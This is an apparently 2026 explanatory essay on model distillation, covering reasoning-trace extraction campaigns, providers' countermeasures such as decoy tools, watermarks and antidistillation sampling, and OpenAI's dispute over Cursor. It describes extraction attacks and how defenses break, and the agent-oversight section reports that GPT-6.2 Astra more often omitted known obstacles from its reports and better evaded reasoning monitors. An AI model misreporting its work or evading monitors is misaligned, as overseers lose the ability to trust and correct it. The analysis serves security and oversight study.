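$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{teacher}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c_j)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_j)\big)$$

L_teacher is the usual fine-tuning loss, averaged over the teacher's tokens. The student's old answers contain n tokens, and c_j is the text before the j-th of them. The second term penalises the student for drifting from its original probabilities, p₀. It doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can be a closed model. On AppWorld, the smaller student scored 7.3% before training, 14.3% after training on actions without the second term, and 17.9% with it.

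The summaries are harder to square with OpenAI's result. Students trained on summaries did at least as well as those trained on full reasoning in all four comparisons, though only the smaller student's lead on SWE-bench (15.1% to 3.9%) is clearly beyond the noise. Suppose that x is the session so far, a the teacher's next action, r its reasoning and s a summary made from r alone. Then the uncertainty about the action, measured as entropy, satisfies

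$$H(a \mid x, r) \le H(a \mid x, s) \le H(a \mid x)$$

so exact reasoning predicts the action at least as well as a summary does. The catch is that, in use, the student must produce the reasoning itself. A small model may write a poor imitation of long reasoning and then act on it, whereas two sentences are easier to get right. A more capable student could get more from the exact version, which would reconcile the two results, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

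### Conflicting estimates

By contrast, Shen and colleagues' student did no better after training on actions alone than before. The training format could be responsible, if the student learned to act without reasoning first. Its better starting point may also have mattered, because a model that already solves a quarter of the issues can search and edit, so it has less to learn from actions alone. If the format was the cause, a collector could fix the problem by changing how the traces are laid out. If the starting point was the cause, models learn mainly the basics from actions and need the reasoning to learn the rest.

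A study of web browsing found an intermediate effect. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a 9-billion-parameter student model on 2,322 successful sessions by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This raised the student's success rate on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, from 31.0% to 41.5%. Training on the actions alone, without the roughly 1,000 characters of reasoning Gemini had written at each step, raised it only to 33.6%, about a quarter of the gain. Cutting the reasoning off partway gave a worse result than removing it, so incomplete reasoning may be worse to train on than none.

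In these experiments, actions alone produced anywhere from none to more than all of the gain from full reasoning, depending on the student, the task and the training format. The highest ratio means little because it comes from Kopiczko and colleagues' smaller student on SWE-bench, which gained less than three points with or without the reasoning. Their study is the most relevant to closed models because it used one as a teacher and gave the student its own reasoning back.

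More reinforcement learning may narrow the gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that when students were trained with reinforcement learning after distillation, material easily available from current interfaces improved their reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning, so their results don't rule out a smaller gap with more of it.

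### The July campaign

In 2026, outsiders extracted hidden reasoning from several providers' models, and OpenAI tied part of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists collecting reasoning among the most urgent kinds of unauthorized distillation.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign.

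Four prompts per user over two days is very light use. Checks for signs of bulk collection, such as a new account that immediately runs at its limit, would have missed most of these users, so OpenAI had to recognise them by what they asked for. Even this small collection could have been useful. If every prompt had yielded the reasoning for one step, the two days would have produced nearly four times as many steps as Kopiczko and colleagues used from Luna on AppWorld, though some prompts may have failed.

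The link to Moonshot is less well supported than Anthropic's February attributions, for which Anthropic at least described the kind of evidence it had. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf but is unsure whether all of it was connected. It cited no technical evidence and told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

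OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not compromise a database or gain direct access to stored user conversations. By that account, they broke OpenAI's terms but did not steal other customers' sessions.

### What the new protections achieved

By November, OpenAI had made its newer model much harder to extract reasoning from. In an internal test of attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts, attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. A collector using the same methods would need 270 times as many attempts to get the same number of traces, and each extra attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice. Such a test covers only the attacks its designers included, so a new method could succeed much more often.

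Anthropic instead measured real traffic. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, gives "early evidence" that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less reasoning data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

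This is better evidence than a laboratory test because real collectors adapt. But Anthropic can count only the collectors it recognises. Any it never noticed are missing from both the before and after figures, and one that changed its methods and escaped notice would look like a success for Anthropic.

Suppose a collector used to get the reasoning for a million coding sessions. A 90% cut would leave 100,000 sessions, as many as Raoof and colleagues used for their largest student model. A 99% cut would leave 10,000, twice as many as Yang and colleagues used. A large laboratory would want far more than that to improve an already good model, so the cut should hurt it more than it hurts a small developer with a weak student model.

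Neither company's figure covers ordinary tool calls and edits, which have to stay readable so that the harness can run the commands and the user can review the changes. OpenAI now scans tool-call arguments for leaked reasoning before returning them, but it still has to send customers normal commands, such as those to open a file or run a test. Anyone with a working account can therefore keep recording actions, and Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned from actions most of what they could learn from Luna's visible output.

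For that material, providers depend on finding and closing accounts, or on marking the output so they can recognise copies later. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

### Honest users among the blocked

Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new system below 0.1%. Because extraction is rare, even a rate that low can mean many mistaken blocks. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 million requests include 10,000 extraction attempts, and the system catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests.

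| Kind of request | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Ordinary use | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |

The system blocks 18,990 requests, 53% of them from honest users. With these error rates, wrong blocks outnumber right ones whenever extraction makes up less than about 0.11% of traffic. If there were ten times as many extraction attempts, only about 10% of the blocks would be wrong. As the protections drive more collectors away, honest users therefore make up a larger share of those still blocked.

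This assumes that the 0.1% is a share of honest requests. 杨's article gives the figure without a unit, and other readings would give it a very different meaning.

- If it is a share of honest accounts, a provider with a million honest customers would wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.
- If it is a share of all blocks, the 9,000 correct blocks in the example would come with about nine mistakes instead of 9,990.

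Errors add up quickly for coding agents because each session involves many requests. At an error rate of 0.1% per request, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In practice they would probably cluster, because a project that sets off the classifier once is likely to do so again. Wrong blocks would then affect fewer users, but some of those users would run into them constantly.

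A mistaken block can also cost money. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) warns that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer. O’Shei reports that if a user or an agent edits an earlier message in a session, OpenAI's interface drops the protected reasoning that came after it. A tool that trims old messages to save space might therefore make the model work out the same things again.

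### Checking an agent without its reasoning

O'Shei objects to the whole approach, arguing that customers pay for reasoning tokens and that those who let agents work unsupervised need a record of why the agent did what it did. O'Shei concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, and seeing it can let someone stop an agent before it does damage. For example, an agent that has decided to delete a database to clear an error may state that plan one step before it runs the command.

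The providers answer that copying is itself a safety problem. Anthropic argues that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, and that these models could help people cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. It cites Zhipu's copying of cyber skills from American models as an example. OpenAI likewise justifies its restrictions on the grounds that copying transfers skills useful for both defence and attack, which is why it tested student models on security work.

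This is a reasonable case for keeping exact reasoning from rivals, but customers have still lost access to that reasoning. They can read the summaries and check the commands, edits and test results. This may be enough for code that nobody has deployed yet, since a reviewer can judge the edit without seeing the model's reasoning. These checks are less useful for an agent that can change a live system, because the damage may be the first visible sign of a bad plan.

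Findings about OpenAI's latest models partly support both sides. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so customers have more reason to want a source other than those reports. OpenAI also found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the raw text would be a less dependable check than before. OpenAI, unlike its customers, can run monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions, and Mowshowitz thinks that for now these could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

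More detailed summaries would help both customers and collectors. Adding OpenAI's existing summaries to Luna's actions raised the smaller student's score on AppWorld from 35.1% to 48.2%. A provider could instead run a customer's own checks on the raw reasoning and return only the alerts, which would warn the customer while giving a collector almost no text to train on.

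## Claude Code's decoy tools and other ways to mark copied output

Since a provider can't hide a coding agent's commands and edits, it may mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them, or alter them so that such a model learns less. A packaging mistake in March 2026 showed that Anthropic had been working on these defences for Claude Code.

### What the leaked code did

On March 31, Anthropic released a routine update of Claude Code that accidentally included an internal debugging file, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anyone who downloaded the update could read the program's source code. Anthropic told CNBC that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Claw Times.

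A developer, Kim (2026), read the source the same day and described two functions meant to hinder distillation. In one, Claude Code adds a field to its requests to have Anthropic's server put false tool definitions into the model's instructions. Kim thinks the purpose is to pollute the training data of any rival who trains on the recorded traffic, since that data would include tools that don't exist.

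Locoremind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026) reproduces the code, which sends the field only if four conditions hold: the build includes the function, the user started Claude Code from the command line, the requests go to an approved provider such as Anthropic, and a remote switch, which is off by default, has been turned on.

It is unclear whether any customer received a decoy. The source code doesn't show how Anthropic had set the remote switch, and commentators disagree about whether the released build could run the function. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the decoys publicly.

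The other function returned a summary in place of the text Claude writes between tool calls. A signature sent with the summary let the server restore the original text at the next step, as Anthropic already did for Claude's reasoning. The function ran only for Anthropic's staff, and a comment in the code indicates that the company was still measuring its effect on speed and capacity.

Locoremind found one more defence, an output format labelled "distillation-resistant" in a code comment. With this format, developers who build on Claude Code get a line such as "Searched 1 pattern, read 2 files, ran 1 command" instead of the tool calls. A student model would learn almost nothing from that line, but developers also can't use it to check which files the agent read.

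### The hidden marks that reached customers

A different function did run on customers' machines. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) reports that, from April 2026, Claude Code checked whether the user had redirected its requests through another server. If so, it also checked for a Chinese time zone, a server address that was Chinese or on a list of known addresses, and a link to a Chinese AI laboratory.

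Claude Code then encoded the answers in the punctuation of its prompt. If the time zone was Chinese, the date 2026-06-30 became 2026/06/30. The apostrophe in "Today's date is" took one of four forms that look nearly identical on screen. Two date formats and four apostrophes give eight combinations, exactly enough to encode three yes-or-no answers.

A developer known as Thereallo discovered the marks by reverse engineering. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) points out that no release notes had mentioned them. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer responsible for Claude Code, described them as an experiment, begun in March, to identify unauthorised resale and possible large-scale distillation. He said the team had since deployed stronger measures and would remove the marks in the July 1 release.

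Like traffic signals, these marks help to identify who is sending requests but can't show that anybody trained a model on the answers.

The secrecy also gave customers a reason for distrust. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly making its Fable 5 model less effective at helping with frontier model development. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's decision to make those limits visible. A changed apostrophe harms an honest user much less than a worse answer, but after two such discoveries a customer might reasonably wonder what other hidden behaviour the program has.

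### What a decoy could prove

A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, purpose and arguments. Suppose, in the login bug example, Anthropic's server adds a false tool called `trace_session` to the real search and editing tools. The user's log doesn't contain this definition, because the server adds it after the request leaves the user's machine. A student trained in the usual way also learns to predict only the tokens Claude wrote. The decoy therefore reaches the student only if Claude calls or mentions it.

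That creates a problem for honest users. Claude Code returns an error when Claude calls a tool it doesn't have, so each call to the decoy wastes a step. A student model can learn to use the decoy only if Claude sometimes calls it, but more frequent calls waste more of everyone's steps. The leaked client code doesn't show how the server dealt with this.

A mark could do less harm if it were a harmless choice between options that work equally well, such as two ways to run the same test. Suppose that unrelated models make a certain choice 1% of the time, and the provider has made its own model prefer it. The provider puts 100 suitable problems to a suspected student, which makes the choice six times. The probability of at least six by chance is

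$$p = \sum_{k=6}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.00053$$

or about once in 1,900 trials. This probability is called a p-value. It is strong evidence if the assumptions behind it are right, but they are easy to get wrong.

The result depends most on the assumed 1% rate. If unrelated models make the choice 3% of the time, a set of 100 probes will produce six or more matches about 8% of the time, so six matches would be very weak evidence of copying. The provider would need to measure the rate in several models that it knows haven't learned from its output. The probes also have to be independent, so 100 versions of the same bug wouldn't work.

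A provider that searches through many possible matches can find one by chance, too. If it tests 40 models for 50 different choices, it runs 2,000 tests and should expect about one result this extreme even if nobody copied anything. It should choose the mark before looking at the suspect model.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark spreads the signal over thousands of word choices instead of a few decoys. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known design. Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" list, which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. The software then adds a bonus δ to the scores of green tokens. If green tokens had a total probability g before, they now have

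$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

Adding a bonus of 3 to the green tokens' logits raises their total probability from 25% to 87%. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student picks up a weak version of the watermark. They call watermarked text radioactive because it leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. They then tested whether the student favoured green tokens more than chance would predict.

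The strength of the result depended on whether the researchers could read the student's token probabilities and whether they had kept the text sent to the suspect.

| Access to the student | Teacher's owner kept the text | Teacher's owner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Answers only | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p < 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

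The hardest case, at the bottom right, is also the usual one for a closed model whose developer collected output through proxy services. In the tests that used answers alone, the team scored 600,000 tokens, which it estimates is around 10,000 queries. The test is much more powerful against an open-weight model such as Kimi or GLM.

By the earlier estimate, Claude may have written 3.9 billion of the new tokens in MiniMax's collection. If marked, they would make up about 2% of a fine-tuning set of 200 billion tokens, below the 5% that the test needed when the owner hadn't kept the text. But that is also hundreds of times as much marked text as Sander and colleagues used, which should make the trace easier to find. It isn't clear from their experiment whether the larger amount would make up for the smaller share.

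The test can also flag a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text. If the probes contain watermarked text and the model repeats some of it, the repeated tokens count as green. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the answers-only setting for a student that had never been trained on watermarked data. They fixed this by scoring each short sequence of tokens only once and ignoring sequences already in the prompt. The correction would matter more for coding agents, which constantly copy names and whole lines from the files they read.

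Later work made the mark easier for a student to absorb. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small proxy model to guess what an unknown student would learn. In place of the same bonus for every green token, token t gets a bonus proportional to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L), \qquad L = \sum_{s \in S} q_s$$

where S is the green list, q_t is the proxy's probability for the token, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. Suppose the proxy gives `refresh` 60%, `renew` 39% and `reload` 1%, and only `renew` is off the list. The method raises the score of `refresh` by 0.234, lowers that of `renew` by 0.238 and barely touches `reload`, at 0.004. The plain watermark would have promoted `reload`, a poor choice, as strongly as `refresh`.

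For detection, the team averages the student's probability of a green token over n different contexts. If the average is ḡ, then a cautious p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(\bar g - \gamma)^2}$$

With a green share of 25%, a student that averages 27% gives a p-value of 0.45 over 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 over 10,000, so a weak trace becomes convincing only over many contexts. The formula is too cautious for rare choices. It would give 0.61 for the six hits in 100 from the earlier example, so that test used the exact calculation.

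On grade-school mathematics problems, the new mark had a p-value of 0.01 and the plain watermark 0.09, with the teacher model equally accurate under both. That is a clear improvement, but a provider that tested a hundred models not trained on its output would still expect about one to reach 0.01 by chance.

A provider that never marked its output may still be able to detect copying with a membership test, which checks whether a model predicts particular texts suspiciously well. Sander and colleagues found that such a test could also reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ if the owner had the exact texts and the student's weights were open. Anthropic roughly meets those conditions if it has kept the traffic from accounts it attributes to Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba, all of which publish weights. But Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which membership tests did little better than chance on large models'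 pretraining data, so a result from a small student fine-tuned for three passes over the same texts may not carry over.

### Output that teaches less

Decoys and watermarks leave a student's abilities mostly intact. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce what the student learns. Their three-step method also uses a proxy for the student.

1. Measure the proxy's loss on a set of problems and compute the gradient g, the direction in its parameters that makes the loss rise fastest.
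2. Make a copy of the proxy and move it a tiny distance ε in that direction, so that it is slightly worse at the problems.
3. For each token the teacher is about to write, compare the two proxies and favour tokens that the worse one prefers.

In symbols, the teacher samples token y with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\frac{\log p_{P+\varepsilon g}(y) - \log p_P(y)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

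where p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, p_P and p_{P+εg} are those of the two proxies, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. The preference of the worse proxy is a good guide because training on a token that it favours pushes a student, to a first approximation, towards a higher loss. The method needs only two extra passes through a small model for each token.

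In the login bug, suppose the added term is −0.5 for refreshing the credential and +0.5 for sending the user back to the login page. At a temperature of 1, the teacher's 70 to 30 split then becomes 46 to 54, so the user gets the teacher's second choice more often than its first.

The team tested this on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the proxy. The teacher could still get 70% of answers right while producing text that left the student worse than before training. Simply making the teacher more random had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes another point in this trade-off, where the teacher's accuracy falls by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

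Although this is a good result for the method, few customers would pay for a coding agent that failed a fifth more often. Fluency can suffer too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows examples of text that looks normal for a few sentences and then repeats one random character over and over. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore also measure how fluent and usable the altered text is.

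Other methods choose what to alter more carefully. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters the sentences where the teacher drops one line of reasoning and tries another. Altering random sentences harmed the student much less, which fits the idea that wrong turns are an especially useful part of a trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the provider rewrites the reasoning before returning it. A student trained on the rewritten reasoning scored about 10%, close to guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

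All of these experiments alter readable reasoning. The largest providers now withhold their models' reasoning, so a collector mostly gets actions. Actions are the worst place for such changes because the computer executes every command, whereas a reader can skip a strange sentence of reasoning. The government advisory's suggestion to alter answers for suspected accounts has the same practical problem.

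### Little room in code

A watermark needs places where several tokens are acceptable, and code has fewer of them than prose. After `cred = refresh(`, for example, the next token is almost certainly `cred`. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 99.9%. If it isn't green but a quarter of the alternatives are, a bonus of 3 raises the chance of an error from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Over a hundred positions this predictable, each with a fresh green list, the chance of at least one wrong token rises from about 10% to more than a third.

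Providers can avoid these errors. Anthropic's newer models already cut off roughly the least likely 1% of the distribution, which would remove the errors but also the mark at those positions. Xu and colleagues' bonus has a similar effect, because it shrinks almost to zero wherever the proxy gives one token nearly all the probability. Sander and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to mark only the passages of code that could reasonably be written in more than one way. In all three cases, the mark has to come from variable names, comments and the order of independent lines, so the provider needs more text to detect it.

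| Method | Material in the experiments | Likely cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy tools | no results disclosed | wasted steps when the model calls one |
| Green-list watermark | chat instructions and encyclopedia text | slightly different wording, and errors in code if applied carelessly |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | mathematics, dialogue and short Python problems | a small loss of quality that grows with the mark's strength |
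| Antidistillation sampling | mathematics | lower accuracy and sometimes garbled text |

Xu and colleagues report that their mark also gave a better trade-off than the plain watermark on the Python problems. Sander and colleagues tested only their student models' programming ability. A student trained entirely on marked text solved 9.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, compared with 12.8% for one trained on unmarked text. The drop may be noise, because the difference is only five problems and a student with half its data marked also scored 12.8%.

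None of these experiments covers an agent's tool calls. A tool call is mostly fixed format plus a file name or command that must be exact, so it has even less room for a mark than ordinary code. The agent's free choices are about what to do next, such as whether to read the test or the source first, or whether to search for `expired` or `credential`. A provider could mark those choices, but a mark that changes the agent's plan can also change whether it solves the problem.

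### Filtering, rewriting and further training

Keeping only sessions that pass their tests, as Yang and colleagues did, leaves a watermark largely in place because the filter doesn't depend on word choice. The same filter may remove many decoys, since a call to a nonexistent tool produces an error. Developers already have other reasons to discard sessions full of errors.

Rewriting affects marks in the wording more than marks in behavior. Any watermark in the original sessions would have disappeared when Grok 4.5 regenerated them for Grok 4.6's fine-tuning, but a preference for one way of working could survive if the rewriting model had already learned it. Rewriting can also add a watermark. Zhipu sent its recordings back through Claude for cleaning, so the cleaned text would have carried a new watermark if Anthropic had been watermarking Claude's output.

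Further training weakens a watermark but doesn't necessarily erase it. Sander and colleagues took a student model whose training data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it again on human-written text. The p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still overwhelming evidence that the student had trained on watermarked text. But the second round of training lasted no longer than the first, and a commercial model may go through much more training after learning from a teacher.

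Methods that try to damage the student look less durable. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, then trained the students with reinforcement learning, and concluded that such defences break easily. This is to be expected, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and so corrects bad habits that lower the student's score. A harmless preference for certain words does not lower the score, so a mark of that kind may last longer.

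### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model's output can also carry traces that nobody added deliberately. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

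The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher, and J the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters on whatever data the student sees. If a student that starts from the same base takes one small step of size η to match the teacher's outputs under squared error, then its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

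$$\Delta^\top(\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so imitation never pulls the student away from the teacher's change, to a first approximation, even on data that have nothing to do with owls. A student with a different base has different parameters, and Δ has no particular meaning for it.

This limits the use of such traits as a mark. Claude's incidental preferences shouldn't pass in this way to Qwen or Kimi, which have their own base models. The finding matters more to a company that distils its own models into one another, because checking the content of the training text won't reveal which traits are being passed on this way.

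### A model that calls itself Claude

People often point to simpler evidence, such as a model that introduces itself as Claude or uses phrases Claude often uses. Training on Claude's answers can cause this, but so can training on public data, which contain a lot of Claude's writing. Yang and colleagues published thousands of Claude traces, *SWE-chat* includes Claude Code sessions, and developers paste Claude's answers into web pages that any crawler may collect.

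Suppose 90% of models trained on secretly collected Claude text sometimes use the name, and so do 60% of models trained only on public data. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a laboratory had copied should raise that to 27% if its model uses the name. The six hits in 100 would be much stronger evidence. If half of all copying students scored that high, the estimate should rise above 99%, provided that the 1% rate was right and the mark wasn't in public data.

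Tool habits fall somewhere in between. Shen and colleagues' student models learned their teacher's format down to the whitespace, so a shared oddity can be a sign of copying. But many developers have good reason to train on Claude Code's tools, because their customers use their models inside it. The leak also made Claude Code's real tool definitions public. Familiarity with those tools is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a habit that serves no purpose is better evidence than a useful one.

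Even a perfect watermark test would show only that marked text entered the training data. The developer might have bought the text, queried the provider's model in breach of its terms, or downloaded a public collection without knowing what was in it. The provider could narrow down the source by giving suspected accounts a mark that no other customer receives. If that mark appeared in the developer's model, the text must have come from those accounts, though perhaps through a reseller.

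## OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor

A provider may prefer not to supply a customer it distrusts, because it is hard to prove that a rival trained on the provider's output. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX bought the company, but reversed its decision in December before any cutoff took effect.

### From the purchase to the reversal

SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In April, SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The companies agreed on an all-stock purchase in June. Fortune (2026) described the goal as a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex. The purchase would leave OpenAI and Anthropic selling their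 models to a competitor's subsidiary.

OpenAI notified SpaceX on August 28, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, that it intended to withdraw its models. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave a contract when the other gets a new owner. The clause applied only for a limited time. OpenAI proposed to end access on November 12 and said the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided. Cursor's users would keep the existing models until then, but OpenAI would not supply its next model, Astra.

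The cutoff would have been less drastic than it sounds. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, which are credentials that let customers use a provider's models and pay for them directly. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic, and it still offered Claude, Gemini and Grok. Losing Astra might have hurt Cursor more than the 5% suggests, because some developers choose a tool for its access to the newest models.

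On November 12, OpenAI temporarily extended access, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and adds Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI did not describe these protections in its announcement. One simple option would be to label every session with the model that wrote it and exclude those labeled as OpenAI's from training.

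### Musk's testimony

OpenAI said in August that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It cited the past conduct of two companies that now belong to SpaceX. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

Musk gave this testimony on April 30, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. Savitt suggested that this meant yes, and Musk answered, "Partly." Asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development, Musk said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

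Musk conceded only that some distillation took place, which is less than OpenAI's notice suggests. OpenAI inferred the breach, reasonably, since xAI's models plainly compete with its own. But the exchange doesn't establish which models xAI used, how much text it collected or whether any of it was code. "Validate" is also ambiguous. It could mean comparing a finished model's answers with GPT's, which involves no training, or using GPT to grade answers during training, which is one of the forms of distillation that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

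OpenAI's notice praises Cursor's team and doesn't accuse Cursor of misusing anything. The decision was based on a prediction about the new owner. An admission of past distillation is relevant to that prediction, particularly because Cursor and SpaceXAI had been training models together since April. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with the same owner about three months later. It may have come to believe that safeguards could manage the risk, used the cancellation window to get better terms, or both. The public record is consistent with either explanation.

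Musk responded, "I couldn't care less," according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. He also called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business," according to tbreak.

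### Why Anthropic stayed

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that his company planned to devote more computing power to Claude in Cursor. Shah and Kalia mention Anthropic's ongoing partnership with SpaceX but report no reason for Anthropic's decision.

Anthropic had two likely commercial motives for not cutting off Cursor. Developers who lost OpenAI's models there might switch to Claude. Anthropic also depended on SpaceX, Cursor's new parent company, for computing power. In May, Anthropic had announced a deal for more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

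Anthropic had been much stricter a year earlier. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf, and the tool regained access to Claude.

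In August 2025, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code ahead of the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Kaplan's point about computing power is a better explanation than rival ownership for why Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Anthropic was short of capacity, and Windsurf would have used it up, while Cursor's new owner was supplying more. If rival ownership had been the deciding factor, Anthropic should have treated the two companies the same way.

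### The chain of contracts

Using an OpenAI model in Cursor involves at least two contracts. The user's contract with Cursor covers what Cursor may do with the user's code and prompts, partly through the user's privacy settings. Cursor's contract with OpenAI covers what Cursor may do with the model and its output. The user may have no agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI relies on Cursor to pass on and enforce its restrictions.

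The change-of-control clause matters because a company usually keeps its contracts when it is sold. Cursor's promises to OpenAI continued after August 14, but Cursor was now part of a group that trained Grok. If a contract restricts only Cursor, there may be room for dispute over how it affects a sister company that receives the same data. Lawyers can address this by extending the restrictions to affiliates. OpenAI says it relies on custom contracts with partners as large as SpaceX, but it has not said whether its old agreement with Cursor covered affiliates.

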